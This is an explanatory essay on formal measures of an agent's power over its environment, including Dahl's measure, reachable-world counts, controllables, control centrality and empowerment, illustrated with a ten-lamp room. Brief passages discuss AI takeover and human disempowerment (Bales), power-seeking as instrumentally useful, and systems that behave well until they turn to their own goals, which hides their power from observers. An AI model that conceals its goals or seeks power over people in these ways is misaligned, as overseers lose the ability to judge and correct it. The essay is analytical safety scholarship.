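# Measuring an agent's power by how much of its environment it can influence

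## What does it mean to measure power by influence over an environment?

An influence-based measure of power quantifies how much of an agent's surroundings depends on what the agent does. Political scientists developed careful versions in the 1950s to compare presidents and senators, and machine learning researchers now use others to compare artificial agents. The subject matters to AI safety because many warnings about advanced AI are claims about power. Checking whether a system has gained power, or whether people have lost it, requires some account of how much each had to begin with.

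The measures share a few basic terms. An agent is anything that can act in more than one way, such as a person, a company, a thermostat or a computer program. Its environment is everything outside it that a given measure takes into account. Suppose the environment is a room with ten lamps, and all that matters is which lamps are on. A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, so here it is a list of ten entries, each "on" or "off". A possible world is one complete way things could turn out. In a model this simple, it is the final state, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible worlds. An event is a set of possible worlds. For example, the event "lamp 4 is on" is the set of the 512 worlds in which lamp 4 is on. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, such as "switch lamp 4 on whenever lamp 3 is off".

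How much power an agent is measured to have depends on what the modeler includes in the environment. In their Alignment Forum series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model whose only variables are the sprinkler and the grass. He may still be able to walk around his garden, but the model doesn't include that.

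### The difference an agent makes

Much of the later work starts from *The Concept of Power*, a 1957 paper in which the political scientist Robert Dahl described two scenes. In the first, a man on a street corner commands all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody thinks he has power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. In the second, a policeman at an intersection where most cars go straight orders them to turn, and they do. Dahl concluded that the power of one actor, A, over another, B, depends on how far A can get B to act differently from how B would have acted anyway.

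He then put a number on it. Let p₁ be the probability that B responds in a certain way if A performs some act, and p₂ the probability that B responds that way if A does not. The amount of A's power is

M = p₁ − p₂.

Dahl gives the example of a student, Jones, who has about a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Asking him politely doesn't change that chance, so Dahl has no power over Jones's reading by that means. Threatening to fail him raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. The maximum is 1, when A always gets B to do something B would never otherwise have done. M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the request always makes the son go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed, M is −1.

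The two probabilities in Dahl's measure can differ even when the agent has no influence, however, and Dahl met this problem when he applied the measure. With James March and David Nasatir, he ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. The only systematic record was of how each senator had voted, so the researchers treated the vote as a sign of what the senator had worked for beforehand. Dahl saw that a "chameleon", a senator who takes no position and just guesses how the majority will vote, would rank at the top if he always guessed correctly. Bills would always pass when he voted for them and always fail when he voted against them, even though the Senate was influencing him and he had no influence on it.

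We can tell the chameleon from a real leader by an intervention that changes what the agent does, leaves everything else as it was, and shows what follows. If someone made the chameleon vote the other way, the bill would still pass unless one vote decided the outcome. Dahl's story about Jones already has this form, since he stipulates that nothing else relevant in Jones's surroundings has changed. But Dahl declined to identify power with cause because he did not want to take on the philosophical problems of causation. Later writers were less cautious, and in 1979 David Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* described a whole line of work, including Dahl's, as having developed the idea of power as a type of causation.

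MacDermott and colleagues belong to the same tradition, but they study agents in general and treat influence as one of several dimensions of agency. In their example, Mr Jones has influence because the greenness of the grass depends on whether he turns the sprinkler on. A language model that talks only to its developers has less influence than one that millions of people use. MacDermott and colleagues list three candidate measures of influence. Channel capacity is the most information that can pass from an agent's actions to what happens afterwards, and it underlies the measure called empowerment. Performative power is how much a firm can change its users' behaviour. Power in Markov decision processes, which are standard mathematical models of step-by-step choice, is how well an agent could do on average over many possible goals.

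Dahl restricted power to relations among people. Performative power fits that restriction because it concerns a firm and its users. Channel capacity and power in Markov decision processes are broader, and can measure influence over objects such as grass and lamps as well as people.

### Adding up different kinds of influence

M describes one act and one response. To compare two actors overall, Dahl distinguished the base of an actor's power (the resources, such as a president's patronage and veto), the means of using it (the promise of a judgeship, the threat of a veto), its scope (which responses the actor can bring about), the number of people who respond, and the amount M. He thought comparisons of power were really about the last three, but he could find no valid way of combining them into a single scale. For example, he could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon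 with near certainty, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought one could say whether he or the police had more power only by treating the two groups and the two kinds of obedience as comparable, and that only the purpose of a particular study could settle whether to do so.

Fifty years later Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, still found no standard of value that measures power as money measures purchasing power. He describes influence by its scope (the aspect of behaviour affected), domain (the number of actors affected) and weight (the probability of success), terms already established in the study of power. (Dahl in 1957 had used "domain" as another word for the base.) Baldwin also quotes Jack Nagel, a student of Dahl's, on why a causal notion of power must specify scope and domain.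 Although "X has power" sounds sensible, "X causes" is nonsense until one says what X causes.

Measuring influence over an environment with a single number therefore requires deciding what to treat as equal. Counting lamps, for example, gives every lamp the same weight. That may be harmless for lamps, but counting people would be a strange way to compare influence over 49 senators with influence over 49 undergraduates, Dahl's example of two groups that are the same size but otherwise very different.

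### Influence, control, ability and inclination

The ordinary word "power" also covers several things that a measure has to distinguish. From here on, an agent has influence to the extent that what happens depends on what it does, whether or not it can choose the result. Control is the ability to reliably bring about a chosen result. Baldwin observes that when the United States Federal Reserve raises interest rates, it usually means to affect the American economy, but the effects reach around the world. The Federal Reserve then has influence abroad even though it isn't aiming for any result there. Max Weber's definition of power, the probability that an actor will carry out his own will despite resistance, is much closer to control.

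Scholars disagree about whether Dahl's concept of power requires intent. The sociologist Steven Lukes argues that the 1957 version is so broad that it includes accidental influence. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that "getting" somebody to do something implies a purpose. That seems right about the English verb, but the formula for M contains only probabilities, and Dahl wrote that the measure does not depend on A's intent. The boy who goes swimming is an example. M therefore measures influence, and it moves towards control only when a later revision makes A's preferences part of the definition. Baldwin dates that revision to 1976.

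An agent can also hold power that it never exercises. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) defines power over a person as the mere ability to get that person to act differently. He therefore allows that AI systems in charge of crucial military and economic systems could dominate people, meaning hold illegitimate power over them, without ever giving an order. Unexercised power is hard to estimate, and a list of resources is a poor guide to it. Baldwin gives the example of aircraft loaded with nuclear bombs when the situation calls for conventional ones and there is no time to reload. The aircraft would be worse than useless in that situation, even though they are formidable for another purpose.

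Some definitions of power include how inclined an agent is to use it, which is a fact about the agent's policy rather than its past actions. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* starts by broadly defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, then adds three more formulations. The first lists six bases of social power from the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven: coercion, reward, legitimate office, group membership, expertise and information. The second is the notional equation Power = Resources × Intelligence, because resources count for little unless the agent uses them well. The third, which the textbook favours, treats power as "not just possessed but exercised". On this view, if two agents have the same resources and abilities, the one that rarely decides to act is less powerful because it will probably influence the future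 far less.

The textbook's formal version of this last idea is prospective power:

Power(π, s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ |I(sₜ)| ].

Here π is the agent's policy and s is the state it starts from. I(sₜ) is the impact the agent exerts in the state at time t, measured in any chosen unit, such as money, energy or wellbeing. The bars make harm count as much as benefit, γ weights later impacts differently from present ones, and E is the average over possible courses of events, weighted by how likely they are under the policy. Suppose two agents could each exert an impact of 10 units at each of three moments, with no discounting. The first always acts, while the second has a one-in-five chance of acting at each moment. Their prospective powers are 30 and 6, although both can do the same things.

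That seems the right answer for forecasting what an agent will do, but it has a drawback for safety because it requires knowing the agent's policy. The same textbook warns of systems that behave as people want for a long time and then suddenly turn to a goal of their own. Anyone who inferred such a system's policy from its good behaviour would greatly underestimate its prospective power. A measure of ability does not require guessing the policy. The formula also leaves open how to calculate I, and any comparison with what would have happened otherwise has to be part of that calculation.

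The remaining distinction is between power to do something and power over someone. Bales uses "power to" for the capacity to take a broad range of actions, while "power over" is Dahl's relation between two actors. Illegitimate power over someone disempowers that person, but gaining power to do things need not disempower anyone. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to do many things, and the patients gain some too.

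### Why arguments about catastrophic risk need a quantity

Bales examines a short argument that AI systems will acquire power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because it helps with almost any goal, which makes it "power to". But one party's gain is another's loss in the case of domination, not "power to", so the argument fails as it stands. Bales thinks there are better arguments, such as that AI systems might take scarce money or land that people need, or might use their abilities to gain power over people.

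Those better arguments depend on how much power AI systems would have. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and judging what counts as "extremely strong" requires some scale. One outcome he considers, in which humanity no longer has a say in the shape of civilisation, is itself a loss of influence. To assess a claim like that, one would want to know how much influence the AI systems have, how much people keep, and over which parts of the world.

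### Ten lamps and four agents

The room with the ten lamps is small enough for exact answers. The lamps are off by default, meaning they stay off if no agent acts. We consider four agents, each alone with the lamps.

| Agent | What it can do | Lamps affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set three of the lamps on or off, each independently | 3 | 30% |
| B | Use one switch that turns all ten on or off together | 10 | 100% |
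| C | Leave the lamps alone, or set every lamp by its own fair coin toss | 10 | 100% |
| D | Nothing | 0 | 0% |

The last column gives the simplest measure of influence, the share of variables an agent affects. An agent affects a lamp if its choice of policy changes the probability that the lamp ends up on. B can move that probability from 0 to 1 for every lamp. C can move it only from 0 to one half, but any change counts, so C also affects all ten lamps. The share measures what an agent is able to do, so B's would be 100% even if it never touched the switch.

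By this measure B and C are equally powerful, and each has more than three times the power of A. That ranking is questionable, because A, with its 30%, can light any one of its three lamps and leave the rest of the room dark, which neither B nor C can reliably do. B cannot light the first lamp without lighting the other nine. C might produce any pattern, but the only one it can produce on purpose is the one that was already there.

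## How is the share of reachable states or possible worlds counted?

The share of lamps ignores which combinations of lamps an agent can produce. Counting possible worlds brings the combinations back in. The simplest count takes the worlds that an agent can bring about for certain and divides by the number of all possible worlds:

S = (worlds that some policy makes certain) ÷ (all possible worlds).

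A can produce every pattern of its three lamps while the other seven stay off, so it reaches 2³ = 8 of the 1,024 worlds, or about 0.8%. B reaches two, the dark room and the fully lit one, for about 0.2%. C and D can each be sure only of the dark room, so both score 1/1,024. (An agent with no options still reaches one world, the one that happens anyway. A purist would subtract it.)

Counting reachable worlds measures power better than counting actions. If B had a hundred buttons that each lit every lamp, it would have more actions but no more power. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) builds this idea into a general theory of options. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each state the rest of the world might be in. Each cell contains the possible world that results. Two rows with identical entries count as the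 same option.

The words "for certain" greatly affect the share. Garrabrant and colleagues define the image of a frame as the set of all worlds in its table. In C's table the coin tosses supply the columns and all 1,024 worlds appear, so a share based on the image would be 100% for C, making it the most powerful agent in the room. But if coins settled the lamps whatever D did, D's table would contain every world in its single row, too. The size of the image therefore depends on how uncertain the environment is as well as on what the agent can do.

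### Time limits and distant states

Any count of reachable worlds also needs a deadline. Without one, a version of A that took a century to switch each lamp would score the same as a version that took a minute. Suppose A can switch one lamp a minute and all three of its lamps start off. It can reach four worlds within one minute (no lamp lit, or any one of the three), seven within two minutes and all eight within three. B can reach both of its worlds within the first minute.

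With a sharp deadline, a world just inside it counts as fully reachable and a world just outside it doesn't count at all. Discounting makes this change gradual by giving each world the weight γᵈ, where d is the fewest minutes the agent needs to reach it and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the weights of A's eight worlds add up to 1 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.81) + 0.729, or about 6.9, and those of B's two worlds add up to 1.9.

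Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, apply the discount to every step of the agent's path. For each policy, they keep a tally for every state, adding γᵗ times the probability that the agent is there at each step t. Each distinct set of tallies counts as one option. An agent in a state with no exit has one option, which is to stay. An agent that can either stay where it is or move back and forth between its state and a neighbouring one where it cannot stay has two. If it can also stay in the neighbouring state, it has three. But an agent that can stay in whichever of the two states it prefers never does better by alternating between them, and Turner and colleagues leave such options out of their main results, though a raw count would include them.

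### Averaging over events

The share of worlds gives C no credit for its coins, because a world either is certain or doesn't count. A measure that Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests in passing allows for probabilities. For every event, take the highest probability that the agent could give it by any policy, then average over all events. With n possible worlds there are 2ⁿ events, so

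T = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_E max_π P(E | π),

where E runs over the events and π over the agent's policies.

This is easy to work out for an agent that can reach k worlds for certain and can do nothing else except choose among them at random. It can make an event certain if the event includes at least one of those k worlds, and otherwise it can give the event no chance at all. A randomly chosen event leaves out any given world with probability one half, so it leaves out all k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Hence

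T = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

A scores 1 − 1/256 (about 0.996), B scores 0.75 and D scores 0.5. Half of all events include the dark room, and C can make those certain by leaving the lamps alone. For the other half, its best option is to toss its coins, which gives each event a probability equal to the fraction of the 1,024 worlds it includes, on average a little under one half. So although C cannot reliably light a single lamp, it scores just under 0.75, almost the same as B.

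D's score looks wrong, since D can do nothing. Half of all events include the dark room, and D "gives" those events probability 1 just as Dahl's man on the street corner "gets" drivers to keep to the right. The fix is to subtract the lowest probability the agent could give each event from the highest, and average the differences. The lowest probability of an event is 1 minus the highest probability of its opposite. Since every opposite is also an event, the lowest probabilities average 1 − T, and the average difference is 2T − 1. This is Dahl's M, calculated for the agent's most effective pair of policies and averaged over events. D now scores 0, B 0.5, C slightly less than 0.5 and A 0.992.

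The other defect is harder to remove. A can reach 8 worlds, and an agent that could set all ten lamps independently could reach 128 times as many, yet their values of T differ by less than 0.004. This is because any set of worlds counts as an event, and about 95% of these sets contain between 480 and 544 of the 1,024 worlds. Nearly all of the sets are arbitrary collections that nobody would think of naming, and an agent that can reach eight worlds can almost always reach at least one world in such a set.

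Events that people might care about, such as "lamp 9 is on", are a tiny fraction of all events. If we average only over the twenty events in which some particular lamp is on or off, B scores 1, C 0.75, A 0.65 and D 0.5. That puts B first and A third, so the ranking depends on which events go into the average. The list of events also depends on how finely we distinguish worlds. Tarsney offers the average only as an example of a complete ranking, before proving that no complete ranking can serve the predictive purpose he has in mind.

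### Events an agent can both ensure and prevent

Another way to deal with D is to count only the events that an agent can both ensure and prevent. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined these "controllables" in *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), the slides that introduced his framework. An agent can ensure an event if some row of its table contains only worlds in the event, and can prevent it if some row contains no worlds in the event.

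In Garrabrant's example, a person either carries an umbrella or doesn't, on a day that is either rainy or sunny, which gives four possible worlds and so sixteen events. If the person must choose without knowing the weather, they control two of the events, "I carry an umbrella" and "I don't". If they can look outside first, they also control "I carry an umbrella exactly when it rains" and its opposite, for a total of four. They don't control the weather in either case. An event is observable if the agent can make its choices depend on it in any way it likes, and Garrabrant proves that no event can be both observable and controllable.

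Dividing the number of controllable events by the number of all events gives a score between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach k worlds for certain, with nothing left to chance, controls an event if the event includes some of those worlds but not all of them. There are 2ᵏ ways in which an event can overlap with the k worlds, and only two of them fail this test, so the share is

(2ᵏ − 2)/2ᵏ = 1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ.

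This equals 2T − 1 for the same agent unless chance or an unknown environment is involved, as it is for C.

| Agent | Worlds reachable for certain | Event average T | Share of events controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| B | 2 of 1,024 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 of 1,024 | just under 0.75 | 0 |
| D | 1 of 1,024 | 0.5 | 0 |
| An agent that sets all ten lamps | 1,024 of 1,024 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

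Controllables correct D's score, and they separate B, which can light the room at will, from C, which can only leave the result to chance. Scores still crowd near the top. C's score of zero is also debatable, because C still influences every lamp.

A worse problem is that a small risk can reduce the share of events an agent controls to zero. Garrabrant adds a third possibility to the umbrella example, a meteor that strikes before the person is born. The person then controls nothing. The meteor world appears in every row, so they cannot prevent any event that includes it or ensure any event that leaves it out. They can still ensure "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella", but they cannot prevent that from being true. In the lamp example, if there is any chance of a power cut that leaves the room dark, the share of events that A controls drops from 0.992 to 0, and the share for an agent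 with all ten lamps also drops to 0. A 1% chance of a power cut would lower A's event average only from 0.996 to 0.991, which seems much more sensible. A usable version of controllables would need someone to choose a threshold, such as being able to make an event at least 95% likely or at most 5% likely.

### Ordering by inclusion

Every score so far treats worlds or events as equally important, but Tarsney also considers an ordering that doesn't. Position X gives an agent at least as much power as position Y if the agent could produce from X every probability distribution over outcomes that it could produce from Y. X gives strictly more power if the agent could also produce other distributions from it. The ordering needs no weights because X offers everything that Y does, whatever the outcomes are worth.

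The same test can compare different agents. A, B and C rank above D because each can leave the room dark, which is all D can do, and can also do something else. The other three of the six pairs are unranked, even though the room contains only lamps. A cannot light the tenth lamp, which B and C can at least affect, but B cannot light the first lamp alone and C cannot light it for certain. B could toss a coin to decide whether to use its switch, which would give every lamp an even chance, but the lamps would then come on all together or not at all, while C's come on independently.

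The ordering still covers some cases of interest. A destroyed agent has only one distribution left, and Tarsney points out that a surviving agent could, with a little idealisation, obtain the same one by doing nothing. Surviving therefore gives at least as much power as being destroyed. Free information never reduces power either, since an agent that has learned something can always act as if it hadn't. But most real decisions close off some possibilities as they open others. A company that spends its cash on a factory can make new things but can no longer buy what the cash would have bought. Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely if ever face options that can be ranked by inclusion.

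He tries to extend the ordering by letting worlds swap labels before the comparison. An agent that sets lamps 4 to 6 then ties with A, which seems right. A also outranks B, because B's two worlds can take the labels of two of A's eight. C remains unranked against both, because no relabelling turns its even spread over 1,024 worlds into anything A or B can produce. When agents' choices fully determine which world results, this version ranks them the same way as counting reachable worlds. It also brings back the assumption that every world matters equally, which inclusion was supposed to avoid.

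A stricter version requires X to extend what Y offers in every direction. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money or computing power might do this. In the lamp room, this version ranks no agent above another. Even an agent that could set all ten lamps would not outrank D, because D's dark room is already certain and no agent can go beyond certainty. Such an agent has what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1, and under plain inclusion it ranks above A, B, C and D.

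Cartesian frames have a related ordering for agents that don't know what state the environment is in. One agent is at least as strong as another if it can match each of the other's options. Formally, there must be a map g from the weaker agent's options to the stronger agent's, and a map h from the states of the stronger agent's environment back to those of the weaker agent's, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) · f

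for every option a of the weaker agent and every state f of the stronger agent's environment. The dot stands for the world that results from an option and a state together. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway in rain, cloud or sun. When she discovers a country road, her table gains a row and loses nothing, so she is at least as strong as before. This ordering also copes better with the meteor. A person who can see the weather ranks above one who can't, even though neither of them controls any event once a meteor is possible.

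### How much of a network one node can steer

Counting worlds doesn't work when the environment contains continuous quantities such as temperatures or prices, because the number of states is infinite. Engineers in control theory, which studies how to steer systems, instead count dimensions, the independent directions in which the state can move. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2012) measure how much of a network a single node can steer this way in *Control centrality and hierarchical structure in complex networks*.

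They describe a network of N nodes by one number per node, and assume that these numbers change according to

ẋ = Lx + bu.

Here x lists the nodes' current states and ẋ is how fast they change. L contains the strength of each link, u is a signal from outside, and b shows where the signal enters. To assess one node, Liu and colleagues let the signal enter at that node alone. The signal pushes the state in direction b, and its effects then travel along the links in directions Lb, L²b and so on, up to Lᴺ⁻¹b. The number of independent directions among these (the rank of the matrix they form) is the dimension of the part of the network that the node can steer. Researchers usually know which links exist but not their exact strengths, so Liu and colleagues define a node's control centrality as the highest rank that any strengths would give, which is also the rank for almost all possible strengths.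 A node with control centrality N can drive the network from any state to any other in finite time, while a node with control centrality 1 can steer only itself.

A node can reach many others and still score low. In a star network, the hub links to every other node and there are no other links. The hub reaches everything, but its control centrality is 2 however large the star is, because it can bring any one outer node to a chosen state but cannot steer two of them independently. Agent B's single switch has the same limit. If the lamps were unconnected dimmers that could take any brightness, A's three separate controls would steer three of the ten dimensions, or 30%. B's one control would steer only one dimension, or 10%, because all the lamps would brighten and fade in fixed proportion. A would then rank above B, the reverse of their order by share of lamps.

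In a network without loops, a node's control centrality is the number of nodes on the longest chain of links that starts from it, so nodes near the top of a hierarchy score highest. Liu and colleagues also computed scores for several real networks, which usually have loops. In a network of ownership among 7,253 US corporations, most nodes scored low, and even the highest-scoring could steer only about 1% of the dimensions. In the 77-node internal network of a manufacturing company, by contrast, a large fraction of the nodes could each steer the entire network.

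The second result probably arises because the network has nearly 58 links per node, counting both directions, and the model lets a signal use all of them, rather than because many members of the company could each run it alone, as a literal reading would suggest. The model assumes that each node's effect on another is proportional to its own state, that effects add up, and that link strengths never change. It puts no limit on the size of the signal, and it counts a state as reachable even if the network only passes through it for a moment. Control centrality also leaves out the energy or effort that control requires, which *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review of the field, lists among the practical issues.

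The score also depends on what counts as a link. *Hierarchy and control of ageing-related methylation networks* applies control centrality to a network built from chemical marks on DNA, where links vary in strength and the analyst must decide which are too weak to include. At the preferred cut-off, nearly all the nodes' scores fell into two narrow ranges. Averaging over a range of cut-offs gave a finer ranking.

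Assuming linear dynamics can be badly misleading. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, tested this assumption on real networks of plants and the insects that pollinate them. They simulated each ecosystem after a collapse, held one pollinator species at a fixed abundance, and gradually strengthened the benefits that plants and pollinators give each other until the system recovered. The sooner it recovered, the more important they judged that species to be. They then gave the same network linear dynamics and calculated how often each species appeared in the smallest sets of nodes that could steer the whole network. Well-connected species tended to be the most useful for recovery, while poorly connected ones appeared more often in the steering sets. The two scores were negatively correlated in most of the 43 networks. In a yeast gene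 network, several genes that could not restore the system had a more than 80% chance of belonging to a steering set.

These results count more against the linear model than against control centrality itself, because membership of a steering set is a different measure that relies on the same model. The comparison also mixes two tasks. Linear controllability means that a network can be steered from any state to any other, whereas Jiang and Lai wanted to rescue an ecosystem from one particular collapse. A species could be useful for that rescue and of little use for anything else.

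## How is influence measured in bits?

Control centrality is measured in whole dimensions and assumes linear dynamics. Counting worlds doesn't assume linearity, but it ignores any effect the agent can't bring about with certainty. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication, avoids both problems. It treats the agent's actions as the signal sent and the later state of the environment as the signal received. The more an observer could infer about the agent's actions from that later state alone, the more influence the agent has.

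### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A lamp that is as likely to be on as off has an entropy of 1 bit. Three such lamps, if independent, have 3 bits in total. A lamp that is on 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits, because its state is nearly certain.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X is an agent's action and Y is the result, then

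I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the result that remains, on average, once we know the action. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to turn a lamp on or off, but because of faulty wiring the opposite happens 10% of the time. We start with 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. After learning what the agent chose we still have 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

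The formula gives the same answer if X and Y swap places, so it can't show which causes which. Dahl's chameleon senator would therefore score well on it. The remedy is again to intervene. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses the probability of each result when someone sets the action from outside. These probabilities, p(y | x), make up the channel. If they are the same for every action, the agent has no influence, as with the chameleon whenever one vote makes no difference.

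### Taking the maximum

The mutual information still depends on how often the agent takes each action. If B always turns its lamps on, an observer learns nothing from finding the room lit. The result was never in doubt, so the mutual information is 0 even though B could have left all ten lamps dark. Channel capacity removes this dependence by using whichever mixture of actions gives the most information:

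capacity = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own later sensor readings. For a sequence of n actions, this is

empowerment = max over p(x₁, …, xₙ) of I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y),

where Y is the sensor reading after the last action. The maximum makes empowerment a measure of ability. In a later paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest imagining that someone has removed the agent's controller and left only its body. What matters is what that body could do, whatever the agent's policy.

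Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why the mutual information has to be maximized over how often the agent takes each action. Their agent has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and one to another. If it takes them all equally often, the mutual information is just over 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), as if the agent had almost no choice. If it takes the odd action half the time, the mutual information rises to 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, as it should for an agent that can reach two distinct states.

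The gap can also grow as the agent plans further ahead. Jung and colleagues describe a world with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap the agent cannot leave. From another state, the two actions lead to different places. Capacity gives an agent there two effective choices whether it plans one step ahead or five. Equal use gives it 2 at one step but 1.14 at five, because many of the 32 five-step sequences end in the trap.

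### Bits in the lamp room

If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable results that the sensors can distinguish. Knowing the action then leaves no uncertainty about the result, so H(Y | X) is 0, and H(Y) is highest when the agent makes all these results equally likely. For the lamps, we assume that the sensors register the whole final pattern.

| Agent | Empowerment in bits | Share of the room's 10 bits |
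|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 30% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.994 | 9.9% |
| D | 0 | 0% |
| An agent that sets all ten lamps | 10 | 100% |

Measured in bits, A scores higher than B by the same margin as when the lamps were dimmers and the measure counted dimensions. Unlike the event averages, the scores don't cluster near the top. An agent with all ten lamps gets more than three times A's score, and that score is the sum of the bits it would get from each lamp separately.

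C's score is harder to accept because the only pattern C can choose is the dark room. Suppose C tosses its coins half the time. The entropy of the final pattern is then about 5.994 bits. Once we know whether C tossed, an average of 5 bits remains (none if it left the lamps alone, 10 if it tossed), so C's action accounts for the other 0.994 bits. A lit lamp shows that C tossed its coins, and a toss leaves the room dark only once in 1,024 times, so C's two actions are almost as easy to tell apart by their results as B's.

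Capacity doesn't measure how well an agent can predict the results of its actions. B knows exactly what the room will look like after it uses its switch, while C has no idea which lamps will come on, yet their capacities differ by only 0.006 bits. Empowerment therefore measures influence rather than control, although the subtitle of the 2005 paper calls it a measure of control.

### Computing it

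When chance is involved, someone has to find the best mixture of actions. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which improves the mixture in rounds:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each result is under the current mixture. Call this p(y).
3. For each action, calculate d(x) = Σ p(y | x) ln [p(y | x) / p(y)]. This number is large if the action's results are unusual.
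4. Multiply the probability of each action by e raised to the power d(x), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d(x) stops changing. That average is the capacity in nats.

One round is enough for the agent with 100 actions. The odd action's result has a probability of 1 in 100, so step 4 multiplies that action's probability by 100, from 0.01 to 1. The other 99 actions share a result with a probability of 99 in 100, so step 4 multiplies each of their probabilities by 100/99, which raises their total from 0.99 to 1. After rescaling, the odd action has a probability of one half.

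Most problems take more rounds, but the number of action sequences is the bigger difficulty. The algorithm treats every sequence of n actions as a separate action, so an agent with five moves has 3,125 sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten. In the version that Jung and colleagues use for continuous states, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences.

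One shortcut, when chance plays no part and few results are reachable, is to try random action sequences and count the different results they lead to, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) do in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. The estimate is never too high, and it approaches the true value as more sequences are tried. In one of their test cases, 91% of the sequences lead to one result and nine other results account for 1% each. By their formula, 100 random sequences would find about seven of the ten results, which gives about 2.7 bits instead of 3.3. This error could matter a great deal for measuring power, because if an agent's most important option is a single rare sequence, such as typing a password, sampling will probably miss it.

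In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) wanted a method fast enough for a robot to use as it moves. They assume that the results of each action follow a bell curve, and a neural network predicts its centre and width. This assumption lets them replace most of the sampling with formulas. On a simulated pendulum, the method correctly gave the highest empowerment to the upright position at rest. The pendulum is a much easier problem than the robot hands they had in mind, and a bell curve would poorly describe the results of an action that could either succeed or fail completely.

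### Choices that change the number

An agent has no single empowerment. The number depends on several decisions by whoever does the measuring.

The number of bits depends most obviously on the time horizon. If A can switch only one of its three lamps a minute, it has 2 bits after one minute, 2.8 after two and 3 after three. Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 cells in which an agent can move one cell at a time in four directions or stay put. Depending on where it starts, the agent can reach between 11 and 46 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 3.46 to 5.52 bits. Cells with high empowerment also tend to have a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze, so a short horizon can indicate something about the whole maze, but only if the maze is much the same throughout. If the horizon is one step too short for an agent to reach a movable box, its empowerment doesn't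 include the ability to push the box.

If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from anywhere, its empowerment is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, wherever it starts. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. The measure is then useless for comparing places, but it can still distinguish an agent that can reach 100 cells from one that can reach only 11.

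The choice of sensors matters even more. The 2005 definition includes only effects the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment. This restriction makes sense for their purpose of finding something an animal or robot could use to guide its own behaviour, but much less sense for judging how dangerous an agent is. If A couldn't see the lamps, its empowerment would be 0, but it could still light three of them. Anyone measuring an agent's power over other people would do better to replace its sensors with the full state of the environment, which Salge and colleagues describe as measuring influence on the overall world.

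Partial sensors can also change the ranking. If the only sensor registers whether lamp 1, one of A's lamps, is on, then A and B have 1 bit each and C has only 0.32, because a single coin toss leaves the lamp dark half the time. Salge and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, an agent whose sensors record every action it has taken, so that each sequence of actions counts as a different result. If we gave D ten switches connected to nothing and included their positions in its sensor readings, D would have 10 bits of empowerment even though it couldn't light any lamps.

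Noise usually reduces empowerment gradually. A 1% chance of a power cut, which reduced A's share of controllable events to 0, would reduce its empowerment only from 3 bits to about 2.93. If the faulty wiring from the first example affected each of A's lamps separately, A would have about 1.6 bits. In continuous environments, some noise is essential. Jung and colleagues point out that without it, actions that lead to even slightly different states count as completely distinct, and empowerment is nearly always at its maximum. They therefore add a small amount of random noise to their simulations. The amount determines how finely the measure distinguishes states. A single dimmer with 100 distinguishable levels carries 6.6 bits, more than twice as much as A's three lamps.

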